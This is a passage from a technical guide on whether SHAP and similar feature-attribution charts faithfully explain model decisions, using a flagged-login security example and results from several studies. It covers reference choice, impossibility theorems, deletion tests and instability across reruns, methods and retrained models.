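| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional reference, knowing that the employee is on the night shift implies a night login, so the expected score rises from 0.5 to 1. The night shift adds 0.5 if it is considered first and 0 if it is considered second, so its attribution is the average, 0.25. The night login gets the other 0.25. Under the marginal reference, the night login gets the full 0.5 and the night shift gets 0.

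This is consistent with the axiom that an unused input gets 0, because Shapley's axioms apply to $v$, and $v$ changes when the night shift is switched on. But a reviewer cares about $f$. A case file that said "being on the night shift raised the score" would be false, because editing that field leaves the score at 1.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal reference is the right one. They treat the inputs as causes of the model's output. Changing one field by hand leaves the others as they were, so replacement values for the other fields should come from the whole population, whatever the first field now contains. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional reference and used the marginal one as an approximation because it was easier to compute, but Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with the marginal reference.

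Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, take the opposite view. In their view, $v(S)$ should be the best guess at the score by someone who knows only the inputs in $S$ and uses what they reveal about the others. They warn that treating dependent inputs as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. But their experiments measure error as distance from the conditional Shapley values, so the results cannot persuade anyone who rejects that definition.

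A stronger objection to marginal references is that they require the model to score cases that cannot exist. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model whose third input is always the product of the first two. Replacing the third input alone almost always breaks that rule. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's scores for them may be arbitrary, and the attributions are calculated from those scores.

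In *RelShap*, Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) show the effect on a rejected loan applicant aged 35. The data include both age and a "life stage" determined entirely by age. KernelSHAP combined the applicant's age with other people's life stages, which produced 35-year-olds labelled "older". It ranked life stage as the top reason, with an attribution of 0.23. When Lee and colleagues allowed only combinations in which life stage matched age, life stage fell to 0 and age became the top reason. They computed both sets of attributions exactly, so sampling error does not explain the difference. The 0 means that life stage added nothing to age in this comparison, but the model may still use the life-stage column.

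Conditional references avoid impossible cases, but developers have to estimate them. Few people in any data set are exactly 5.879 feet tall, to use an example from Chen, Covert and colleagues, and fewer still also match on ten other inputs. Developers therefore need a second model of how the inputs are related, and they can rarely check its accuracy because the true distribution is unknown. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found that conditional Shapley values are highly sensitive to sparse data. Researchers are still trying to improve these estimates, most recently with large pretrained models for tabular data, as in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

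Even perfect estimates would leave a problem that Kumar and colleagues derive, which is that a duplicate column changes the other bars. Suppose the expected scores follow the running example, where the night login gets 0.30 and the download 0.35. Now the log gains a second column that records the same download under another name. The night login comes after at least one of the two columns in two thirds of the orders, up from half, so it gets its larger contribution of 0.50 more often:

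$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.10) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.50) \approx 0.37$$

The two download columns get about 0.14 each, or 0.28 together. The night login now has the longest bar, although every session still gets the same score.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two references a "catch-22" and advise against Shapley explanations outside narrow settings. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply that each reference suits a different purpose. They trained a linear model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution, and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with the average. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the marginal ranking. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes measured in leukemia patients. They recovered more of the 40 with the conditional ranking, because it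 gave weight to related genes that the model had left out.

The loan experiment was hardly a fair contest. In a linear model, the marginal attribution of an input is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the input's coefficient and $\mu_i$ its average. This is exactly how much the output changes when someone sets the input to its average, so the marginal ranking was bound to do well. The experiment is still useful as an illustration of what marginal attributions measure.

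The same property makes the marginal reference the better default for a case file. Its attributions describe what moved this model's score, and the reviewer can check parts of that description with what-if queries. Conditional references are more useful in an audit for hidden proxies. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional attributions also gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use but which is closely related to waist size. If the unused variable were ethnicity, that credit would be a reason to look for a proxy among the inputs the model does use.

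### How the variants compare in offline tests

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight variants on five data sets and two kinds of model, counting a fixed reference of zeros and a fixed reference of averages as separate variants. In the deletion test, they removed inputs in order of importance and measured how soon the model became uncertain. In the insertion test, they put the inputs back and measured how soon its confidence returned. Sensitivity is how much an attribution changes after a small change to the case, relative to the change in the score. The table gives each variant's average rank among the eight. The last column shows how often the study's fast neural network and a slow, careful KernelSHAP calculation ranked the same input first.

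| Reference | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Sensitivity rank (lower is better) | Same top input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 4.10 | 90% |
| Fixed, average | 0.19 | 0.83 | 5.21 | 83% |
| Uniform | 0.15 | 0.76 | 2.81 | 86% |
| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 3.66 | 80% |
| Joint-marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 3.51 | 82% |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 4.73 | 63% |
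| Search counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.77 | 5.21 | 53% |
| Filtered conditional | 0.18 | 0.95 | 6.77 | 90% |

No variant is best on every measure. The filtered conditional reference is the best on insertion but the worst on sensitivity, and the uniform reference is the steadiest but does poorly on insertion. The zero reference leads on the deletion test, but the differences are small compared with their margins of error, so this is weak evidence that it is better on that test. The marginal and joint-marginal variants ranked the inputs in largely the same order, while the zero reference produced rankings unlike those of the variants based on real data.

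Oliveira e Silva and colleagues attribute the differences between variants to the definitions rather than to approximation error. That is plausible for most of the variants but harder to accept for the conditional and search counterfactual ones, where the fast network's top input often differed from that of the careful calculation. The choice of variant also did not matter for accuracy when the researchers showed reviewers the charts, since no variant reliably improved decisions.

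### Choosing the reference and showing it

Offline tests cannot show which comparison is best, so the choice has to depend on the question the reviewer is asking. Merrick and Taly suggest phrasing that question as a contrast. They examined a high-income borrower whom their model rejected with a predicted default risk of 0.28. Compared with all applications, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. Compared with accepted applications only, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. A rejected borrower who asks why others got a loan needs the second comparison, because the first would make those three inputs appear to have played no part.

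The flagged session should be compared with the employee's own past sessions to explain why it scored higher than that employee's usual sessions, and with colleagues' sessions on the same shift to explain why it scored higher than other night-shift sessions. A closely matched reference group also produces fewer impossible combinations of feature values, because its members already resemble the case.

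The team should fix the reference for each type of question before anyone opens the case, because someone who has seen several charts can pick the one that supports a decision they have already made. The team should record which cases are in the reference group, how many there are, and which type of reference the software uses. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a different set of reference cases defines different Shapley values. Developers sometimes save time by replacing thousands of reference cases with a few cluster averages, which also changes what the bars measure.

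The plot should then include a description of the reference, such as "Compared with 500 random night-shift sessions from March; marginal reference; average score 0.15". *OperatorSHAP* (2026), a paper on attributions for physics models, also recommends reporting the reference, because different references answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist, centered on such choices, for studies that report attributions.

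The reviewer should see a second plot next to this one, made with another defensible reference. For the flagged session, the download has the longest bar against both the quiet account and the night-shift account, and the new device gets 0.10 in both. The case file can include these two findings with some confidence. It can include only a qualified finding about the night login, which raised the score compared with a quiet account but made no difference compared with a night-shift one.

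A reviewer can often recognize a poor reference by its starting score. In the income example, the starting score is 0.82 with the uniform reference, while the average prediction for real people is 0.24. Another warning sign is a long bar beside an ordinary value, such as a capital gain of zero. So is a bar for an input that the model does not use, which a reviewer can spot by comparing the chart with the developer's list of inputs. A missing bar is harder to notice. An input gets an attribution of 0 whenever it has the same value in the case and a fixed reference, no matter how heavily the model relies on it. This happened to the night login when the case was compared with the night-shift account.

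Impossible combinations never appear on the chart, so the reviewer has to ask for them. The developer can print 20 of the mixed cases that the software scored while computing the attribution. Someone who knows the field can find the impossible ones, such as a 35-year-old labelled "older", in a few minutes.

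## Testing whether the attribution describes the model's behaviour

An attribution is faithful if it describes what the model does, whether or not the model is right. What-if queries can test this. For the flagged session, the table sets the bars from both references beside the fall in score when each sign is absent:

| | Bar, quiet-account reference | Bar, night-shift reference | Fall in score without it |
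|---|---|---|---|
| Night login (N) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bulk download (D) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| New device (V) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.15 |

The falls in score are the same whichever reference the chart uses. Both charts understate the night login's effect. The first splits the 0.40 interaction between the two inputs, while the second assigns all of it to the download and includes the login's own 0.10 in the starting score. An analyst who took the second chart's bar of 0 to mean that the night login made no difference would be wrong by 0.50.

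The falls can't be treated as shares of the score, because two of them include the same 0.40. If the query uses the reference's values, an input's bar matches its fall when the input doesn't interact with the others, as with the new device. The same is true of every input in a purely additive model.

### What a chart guarantees about small changes

A yes/no input allows only one change, but many inputs are amounts. A reviewer may want to know whether the score would have been lower if the employee had copied slightly less. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022; journal version 2024) proved that, for many kinds of model, an attribution alone cannot answer such questions.

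They treat the question as a test between two claims, such as "near this case, the score rises with the download" and "near this case, it falls". A reader looks at the bars and picks one. Specificity is the reader's chance of being right when the first claim is true, and sensitivity is the chance when the second is true, each measured on the least favourable model. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

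A coin toss already reaches this limit, scoring 0.5 on each measure, and so does always giving the same answer, which scores 1 on one measure and 0 on the other. So no way of reading the bars is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the attribution of its own function. The input must be able to vary continuously around its value in the case, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to inputs with more than a few separate values. Part of the reference must lie outside the small interval the reader is interested in. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate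 size meet this condition, but linear models do not. The theorem does not cover the three yes/no inputs of the running example, so explaining the proof requires a different example.

Suppose that a model uses only the size of the download. The employee copied 5 GB, the reference is a session with 0 GB, and the reader cares about sizes between 4 and 6 GB. Here are three possible models, whose scores follow straight lines between the points shown:

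| | Score at 0 GB | Score at 4 GB | Score at 5 GB | Score at 6 GB | Bar for the download |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Model B | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Model C | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.15 |

Models A and B produce the same attribution chart, but copying slightly less data lowers the score in A and raises it in B. Models A and C behave identically between 4 and 6 GB, but their bars have opposite signs.

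The general proof uses the same construction. By linearity, every input the model ignores has an attribution of zero, so by completeness the download's attribution equals the difference between the case's score and the average reference score. We can therefore choose any behaviour near the case and still produce any attribution we want, by raising or lowering the scores farther away to change the average. This means that for any rising behaviour and any falling one, there are two models with the same attribution, and a reader who sees only the attributions has to give the same answer about both.

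### How often the sign is wrong

A worst-case theorem might depend on contrived models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They used simple models of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard bell curve, and computed attributions for the case $x = 1$. They report that the attribution and the slope at that case have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of these models.

A calculation with $n = 2$ shows where such figures come from. Suppose the reference values average 0 and their squares average 0.6. The attribution is then $0.4a - 1$, which is positive only if $a$ exceeds 2.5, while the slope is $2a - 1$, which is positive if $a$ exceeds 0.5. The signs disagree when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens in about 30% of the models. With a single reference case at 0.8, close to the case itself, they would disagree in only about 2%. This is another reason to prefer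 a closely matched reference when the question is about small changes.

The researchers trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular data sets, one of them about credit approval, and three image data sets. They explained 20 test cases per network. In the recourse task, they used an input's attribution bar to predict whether raising that input would increase the output more than lowering it. In the spurious-input task, they used the bar's length to predict whether the output was sensitive to the input. They found the true answers with what-if queries, scoring 20 copies of the case with one input moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

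SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all of these experiments. On tabular data, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the case) sometimes did much better. These three methods use only the model's behaviour near the case. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues could not tell in advance which method would suit which task. They didn't test tree ensembles such as XGBoost models, so the results are weaker evidence about those.

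People do draw conclusions that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's survival result. That inference needs a direct check, as the night login's bar of 0 shows.

### Deletion tests

The deletion test that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used to compare references says more with a control that replaces the same number of inputs chosen at random. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, ran such a test on six models that predict whether a shipment of medical supplies goes by air or by truck and ship. The data have 5,964 shipments and 47 inputs. These are the results of replacing five inputs:

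| Inputs replaced | Average change in probability | Range over the six models | Predictions flipped | Average change with values from real shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five by SHAP | 18.3 points | 14.0–24.4 | 22.5% | 19.3 points |
| Top five by LIME | 16.3 points | 9.2–23.7 | 17.8% | 17.9 points |
| Five at random | 4.7 points | 3.5–7.2 | 5.2% | 5.9 points |

The last column corrects a flaw in the main test, which replaced each input with its average. Of the 47 inputs, 43 are yes/no indicators, mostly for the destination country, so their averages can be impossible values, such as a shipment that is 13% bound for Nigeria. Balfaqih and Arief therefore repeated the test with values drawn at random from the training data. The gap remained, and the SHAP ranking beat all 20 random orders for every model in each of 20 training runs.

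This is good evidence that both methods pick out inputs the models use, but the control is weak because most of the 47 inputs barely matter to any of the models, and five chosen at random often include nothing important. Balfaqih and Arief also ranked the inputs once per trained model, so the result supports each model's overall ranking more than the chart for any one shipment.

The freight result and the theorem are compatible because they concern different changes. In the download example, a deletion test replaces 5 GB with the reference value of 0 GB. The score falls from 0.80 to 0.45 in both Model A and Model B, which matches the length of the bar, so both charts pass. But moving from 5 GB to 6 GB raises the score by 0.10 in one model and lowers it by 0.10 in the other. SHAP builds its values from replacements like those in a deletion test, so it should do well on such tests. The theorem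 concerns small moves near the case. It is also about guarantees that hold for every model, including the least favourable, whereas the freight figures are averages over six trained models. A chart that passes a deletion test is evidence that its top inputs matter to the score, but it does not reliably show how a small increase or decrease in any of them would change the score.

### What the reader has to know about the model

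Günther and colleagues showed that SHAP values become informative about other cases when trees are shallow. They also worked out what kind of simplicity this requires.

Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP is uninformative even for additive models if each input's contribution can be a tree of any depth. In an additive model, each SHAP value equals the input's own contribution minus that contribution's average. It reflects the contribution only at the case's exact input value, and a deep tree can assign a completely different contribution to the next value. Gradients are informative if there is a limit on how steep the score can be and on how quickly the steepness can change, but a limit on steepness alone is not enough.

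A single what-if query has the same weakness. If an altered copy of the case gets the opposite decision, the reader learns the decision for that copy but not for the cases near it. The query becomes informative if the reader also knows the copy's score and how fast scores can change. Finding the closest copy with the opposite decision is informative even for very complex models, because every case closer to the original than that copy must get the original decision. Practical searches rarely guarantee that they have found the closest copy.

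Even a simple model's chart can be uninformative when SHAP uses cases that could never occur. Suppose two inputs are equal in every real case, like the night login and the night shift in the earlier example. With a marginal reference, SHAP also scores cases in which they differ. Günther and colleagues showed that changing the model's scores for only those impossible cases can change the SHAP values, even though every real case keeps its score.

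They regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be useful. Explanations that state a rule without exceptions, such as "every session with a night login and a bulk download gets flagged", are informative for trees of any depth.

### Inputs that cannot change the decision

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, judge Shapley values against rules that have no exceptions. They look for the smallest sets of inputs whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the other inputs are. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets, and irrelevant otherwise. Suppose the security team flags every session that scores at least 0.50. A night login and a bulk download together guarantee a score of at least 0.70, and they are the only smallest set that guarantees a flag. The new device is therefore irrelevant to the flag, although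 it has a bar of 0.10.

Their own example is more extreme. A decision tree with four yes/no inputs outputs 1 if the first input is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. In the case to explain, every input is 0, so the output is 0. Changing any one of the last three inputs flips the output, but changing the first makes no difference as long as the other three stay at 0. The exact Shapley values are 0.1719 for the irrelevant first input and −0.1198 for each of the relevant ones, so the irrelevant input has the largest attribution by absolute value.

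The calculation is correct. It uses a uniform reference, in which all 16 combinations of inputs are equally likely and 3 of them give an output of 1. Knowing only that the first input is 0 doubles the chance of an output of 1, from 3/16 to 3/8, and most of the terms in the Shapley average reflect comparisons of this kind. The axiom that assigns zero attribution to unused inputs doesn't apply, because the tree uses the first input for other cases.

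Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no inputs. In 61.72% of them, at least one case gives an irrelevant input a longer bar than a relevant one, and in 1.90%, at least one case gives an irrelevant input the longest bar. Each function has 16 cases, and by their counts the first problem affects about 10% of all cases and the second 0.16%. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), showed that relevant inputs can get a Shapley value of exactly 0. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that yes/no functions that rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one exist for any number of inputs.

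These examples prove that a long bar in a case file, even one computed exactly, does not establish that the decision depended on that input. Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" as explanations, which goes further than the evidence. Their count gives equal weight to every possible function, and most of these are far more erratic than anything a developer would train. Their test of relevance is also all or nothing, so it treats an input that matters in one rare combination like one that matters everywhere.

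### Necessity and sufficiency

Necessity and sufficiency scores replace the all-or-nothing definition with frequencies. In *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) define the necessity of an input as the share of changes to it that alter the decision while everything else stays the same. To measure sufficiency, they copy the input's value into cases with the opposite decision and count how many switch.

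In the flagged session, the night login has a necessity of 1 because the same session with a daytime login scores 0.30, below the threshold of 0.50, and is not flagged. Six of the eight possible sessions are unflagged. Giving them a night login would flag only the two that have a download and a daytime login, so the night login's sufficiency is 1/3 if the six are equally common. The download also has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 1/3, and the new device scores 0 on both. The session therefore would not have been flagged without the night login, but a night login is usually not enough to get a session flagged.

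Chowdhury and colleagues applied the scores to four models that predict whether a drilling site holds oil or gas. They expected the input ranked highest by LIME or SHAP to be the most necessary on average, then the second, and so on. For two of the models, naive Bayes and a voting classifier, the second-ranked input was more necessary than the first under both methods. SHAP's rankings agreed with sufficiency for all four models. The two failures are not fully independent, because naive Bayes has five of the seven votes in the voting classifier. The method also assumes that each input can change without affecting the others, which is rarely true of real records.

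### Signs that can replace each other

What-if queries that change one input at a time fail when either of two signs is enough for a high score. Suppose a model gives 0.80 to any session with a night login or a bulk download, and 0.05 to all others. If a session has both signs, removing either one leaves the score at 0.80, so testing them separately would suggest that neither matters. Shapley values do better, giving each sign 0.375, but they would be the same for a model that requires both signs for a score of 0.80.

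*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) reports both problems in an audit of seven text-based decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each of a few permitted answers and write no text. One model read a note about a patient with a drooping face and slurred speech and gave a 98.7% probability that the patient needed immediate care. Removing any one word changed that probability by less than a percentage point, and the five words whose removal changed it most included "glasses" and "insistence". KernelSHAP ranked "slurred" first, but it ranked "ambulance", from the same sentence as "insistence", second.

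Delaunay also planted rules with code words, so that the correct explanation was known. When either of two words was enough to trigger the rule, 64% of the words that single-word removal ranked highest were real triggers, compared with 74% for LIME and at least 97% for SHAP. All the methods did well when the rule required both words. But SHAP's values could not show which kind of rule was at work. Four model runs can:

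$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{only } N) - f(\text{only } D) + f(\text{neither})$$

A positive result means that the two signs reinforce each other, and a negative result that they can replace each other. For the flagged session, with the new device left in place, the result is 0.80 − 0.25 − 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.40, which is the interaction that the chart had split. For the model in which either sign is enough, the result is −0.75. In Delaunay's test, with all the other words absent, the result was correctly positive or negative in 98% to 100% of cases.

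Knowing the sign of an interaction can help an outsider predict the model's decisions. Delaunay asked four other language models to predict one audited model's decisions on 55 new texts, 30 of which contained only some of the trigger words. The most accurate, Gemma4-31B, was right 80% of the time both without an explanation and with SHAP values. Adding the signs of the interactions raised this to 98%. A second model improved from 75% to 96%, but the other two gained little or nothing. The rules were artificial and the predictors were not people, so the experiment mainly shows that the interactions contained information the SHAP values lacked.

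### Running the tests on one case

A team can test one chart with far fewer model runs than it may take to compute it. In the freight study, each SHAP explanation took 10,000 runs, because Balfaqih and Arief combined 400 groups of inputs with 25 reference cases. The following plan, for a case with 54 inputs, takes 237:

| Test | Model runs |
|---|---|
| Replace the five inputs with the longest bars, using five sets of values | 5 |
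| Do the same to 20 random groups of five inputs | 100 |
| Try 20 realistic values for each of the five inputs, one input at a time | 100 |
| Score every combination of the five inputs, each either as in the case or at a typical value | 32 |

The team should run the deletion test first, because a chart that fails it needs no further testing. If the chart's ranking were arbitrary, its top five inputs would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of moving the score more than any of the 20 random groups. The random groups should include only inputs whose values change when replaced, or they will be as easy to beat as the control in the freight study. If the five longest bars include both red and blue ones, their effects can cancel out, so the team should replace the two colours separately. Replacing red inputs should lower the score, and replacing blue ones should raise it.

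The what-if queries come next, and their values should cover the range that matters to the reviewer. For the download, this might be every size that staff on the same shift have copied in the past year. How many values are enough depends on how fast the score can change. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for the chance of detecting that a model is sensitive to an input after $n$ random queries:

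$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Here $\delta$ is the width of the range, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in the score that matters, and $L$ is the most the score can change per unit of the input. With $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, five queries give a 92% chance. If ten inputs may all change together, a chance of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, so the team should change one or two inputs at a time. The scores of tree models jump at their splits, so no $L$ exists. For a single input, the developer can instead try one value between each pair of neighbouring splits, which covers every score the model can give.

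The combinations in the last row show whether any of the five inputs reinforce or substitute for each other. They matter most when a what-if query changes an input with a long bar and the model's output stays the same.

Impossible cases can invalidate any of these tests. Suppose the log records both the login time, 02:14, and a yes/no field for night logins. Switching only the yes/no field produces a daytime login at 02:14, which cannot exist. The team should change the event itself, for example by moving the login to 14:14, and recompute every field that depends on it. Drawing values from real records is not enough to prevent impossible cases. In the freight study's improved test, each country indicator was 0 or 1, but a shipment could still have two destinations or none.

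Changing one field alone still shows whether the model uses that column. The team should record in the case file which change it made, for example: "When we moved the login to 14:14, recomputed all dependent fields and left the download and device unchanged, the model scored this session 0.30 instead of 0.80."

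## Checking reruns, other methods and retrained models

The tests so far apply to a single chart, but the same session may get a different chart if the developer reruns the software, switches to another attribution method or retrains the model. A reviewer should know how far each change moves the bars before writing a "top reason" in the file. Reruns come first because, without them, a reviewer may mistake random noise for a difference between methods or models.

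### Rerunning the same calculation

KernelSHAP and LIME usually rely on random samples, so two runs on the same model and case give slightly different attributions. Developers often fix the random seed, the number that determines which samples are drawn. The software then draws the same samples every time, which makes the attributions repeatable but no more accurate.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, shows how to measure this noise before looking for anything else. Patel tested whether attributions change when a developer sorts people's ages into a few bins before the model receives them. Patel used one fixed random forest, which predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and explained its predictions for the same 120 people with and without the bins.

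Patel first reran both methods on the unbinned data with new seeds. Between two runs, age's share of the total bar length typically moved by 0.09 percentage points with KernelSHAP and by 0.44 points with LIME. A change smaller than this noise floor is no evidence of an effect. Binning moved KernelSHAP's age attribution by 2.4 to 59 times its floor with all six versions of the bins. LIME's change exceeded its floor with only two of the six, so someone who skipped the reruns could have reported four effects no larger than noise.

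Binning had almost no effect on the rankings. The median rank correlation between the binned and unbinned orders, where 1 means an identical order, never fell below 0.979, and the top three inputs were typically the same. For LIME, two runs on unchanged data agreed less (0.944) than the binned and unbinned runs did (at least 0.986). Patel used the same seeds for the binned and unbinned runs but different ones for the reruns, so this comparison doesn't show that binning makes LIME more stable. In this study, a reviewer who read only the top three inputs would have noticed no change, but any figure quoted for the size of the age bar would have depended on the bins.

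Hwang and colleagues found much less reassuring results for rankings. When they explained a neural network that predicts loan defaults from ten inputs, the leading input differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs on the same applicant. On two smaller data sets, the leading input kept first place in about 96% to 97% of runs. Rankings could change even when the model's prediction was confident. Each run drew 100 new reference cases. The researchers let KernelSHAP score up to 1,024 groups of inputs, which is every group that ten inputs can form, so the noise on the loan data probably came from the reference cases. The attributions changed little between runs, but a small change can reorder inputs whose attributions are almost equal.

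Replacing the 100 sampled reference cases with 100 cluster averages removed most of the variation between runs. But on the loan data, the top three inputs then differed from those computed with all the training data by more than the researchers' threshold in 78% to 90% of comparisons. A team that tests only whether reruns agree would prefer the cluster averages and miss this difference.

A workable rule is to run the explanation ten times, with new seeds and, if the software samples its reference cases, a new sample from the same population. The file should give the median and range of each input's attribution, and name a top input only if it leads in all ten runs. Five runs are too few because an input that leads in only 70% of runs has a 17% chance of leading in all five, but a 3% chance of leading in all ten. The loan explanations took about ten seconds each, so ten runs would take under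 two minutes. Exact TreeSHAP values with a fixed reference need no reruns.

### Comparing two methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attributions at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. To compare methods, they looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the attribution values themselves could not be compared across methods.

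Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these habits. Four give the share of top inputs that two charts have in common, counting either every shared input or only those with the same rank, the same sign, or both. The other two compare how the charts rank inputs that the user selects. The researchers then showed people pairs of conflicting charts and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

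SHAP and LIME ranked inputs differently in a recent credit study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026). Pratama and Tseng combined five models into one that predicts loan defaults, then ranked its 17 inputs by average importance, using 100 applicants for SHAP and 50 for LIME. The two top-ten lists had eight inputs in common. The rank correlation for those eight (Kendall's tau) was 0.43, meaning the methods put 20 of the 28 pairs in the same order and 8 in the opposite order. With so few inputs, chance alone could produce a correlation of this size (p = 0.18). Owning a home ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. Because these rankings cover many applicants, the study doesn't show how often the two methods' charts for one applicant would disagree.

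Their system averaged the two sets of scores and passed the top four inputs to a language model that wrote a rationale. Pratama and Tseng conclude that such an average is not a consensus because it depends on how the developer rescales each method's numbers. They suggest combining the lists as unordered sets.

They also report that the attribution for the applicant's income had the same sign for only 53% of applicants, and treat this as instability. That interpretation is doubtful, because an even split across applicants is normal in a linear model with a marginal reference. An input's attribution in such a model is positive when the input is on one side of its average and negative when it is on the other. Instability is a problem when the sign changes for the same applicant.

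Two methods can agree because they do similar arithmetic, so a reviewer cannot take one as confirmation of the other. Krishna and colleagues found that, on data about criminal defendants, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input's value. But each method in the first pair strongly disagreed with each method in the second, so the two pairs could not both be right about the same predictions.

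SHAP and LIME with a wide neighbourhood agree exactly on the flagged session, but both understate the effect of removing the night login. Disagreement also doesn't show that either method is wrong, because the two can measure different things.

The team should therefore choose the method that suits the question before opening the case, and name it in the file. If a second method picks out the same inputs but ranks them differently, the file can list the inputs without ranking them. What-if queries can settle specific disputes about how the model behaves.

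### Why retraining can reorder the inputs

Developers can usually train many models that are almost equally accurate but rely on their inputs differently. These models are called the Rashomon set. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) warns that an explanation of one accurate model may reflect only one of many mechanisms that fit the data.

The problem is worst when inputs are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such inputs can have all three of these properties:

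- **Faithful.** If an input is more important than another in a model, the ranking puts it higher.
- **Stable.** The same ranking applies to every near-equal model.
- **Complete.** The ranking decides every pair, without ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness that makes the bars add up.)

Let $\phi_j(f)$ be the importance of input $j$ in model $f$. The proof starts from two near-equal models, $f$ and $f'$, that disagree about inputs $j$ and $k$:

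$$\phi_j(f) > \phi_k(f) \quad\text{and}\quad \phi_k(f') > \phi_j(f')$$

A complete ranking must put one of the two inputs first. Suppose it is $j$. Because the ranking is stable, it also puts $j$ first for $f'$. But a ranking faithful to $f'$ must put $k$ first, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts $k$ first, the same argument applies to $f$. Caraker and colleagues verified the theorem with the proof checker Lean.

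Everything depends on whether two such models exist. They do if the inputs play exactly symmetrical roles in the data, because a developer could swap the two columns in any model and get an equally accurate one with the importances exchanged. Real inputs are rarely that symmetrical. In the experiments, retraining reversed the order often only when two inputs were both strongly correlated and similarly important:

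| Data | Pair of inputs | Correlation | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | Largest perimeter and largest area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Breast tumours | Mean area and mean number of concave points | 0.82 | 2% |
| Simulated credit files | Income and debt-to-income ratio | 0.99 | 8% |
| Simulated credit files | Income and credit score | 0.98 | 0% |

Caraker and colleagues open with an example in which SHAP can name income and debt ratio as the top driver in about half of retrained models each, so the reason given to a refused applicant depends on the random seed. In their own simulation, the order of these two features reversed only 8% of the time, so the example describes a possible worst case. They also found no unstable pairs in a real set of 32,581 loans, which has the same size and column names as Pratama and Tseng's data. On what appears to be the same data, then, retraining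 did not change the order of correlated inputs, but switching from SHAP to LIME changed the top of the list, so passing one of these checks does not make the other unnecessary.

Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public data sets, training 20 models on each. In 52 of them (68%), at least one pair of correlated inputs changed order in more than 10% of the models. The rate was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for those with 20 or more. Part of this increase comes from the definition, because a data set counts if it has even one unstable pair, and data sets with more inputs have more pairs. The survey shows that many data sets have an unstable pair, but not that 68% of rankings are mostly wrong.

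### From whole data sets to one case

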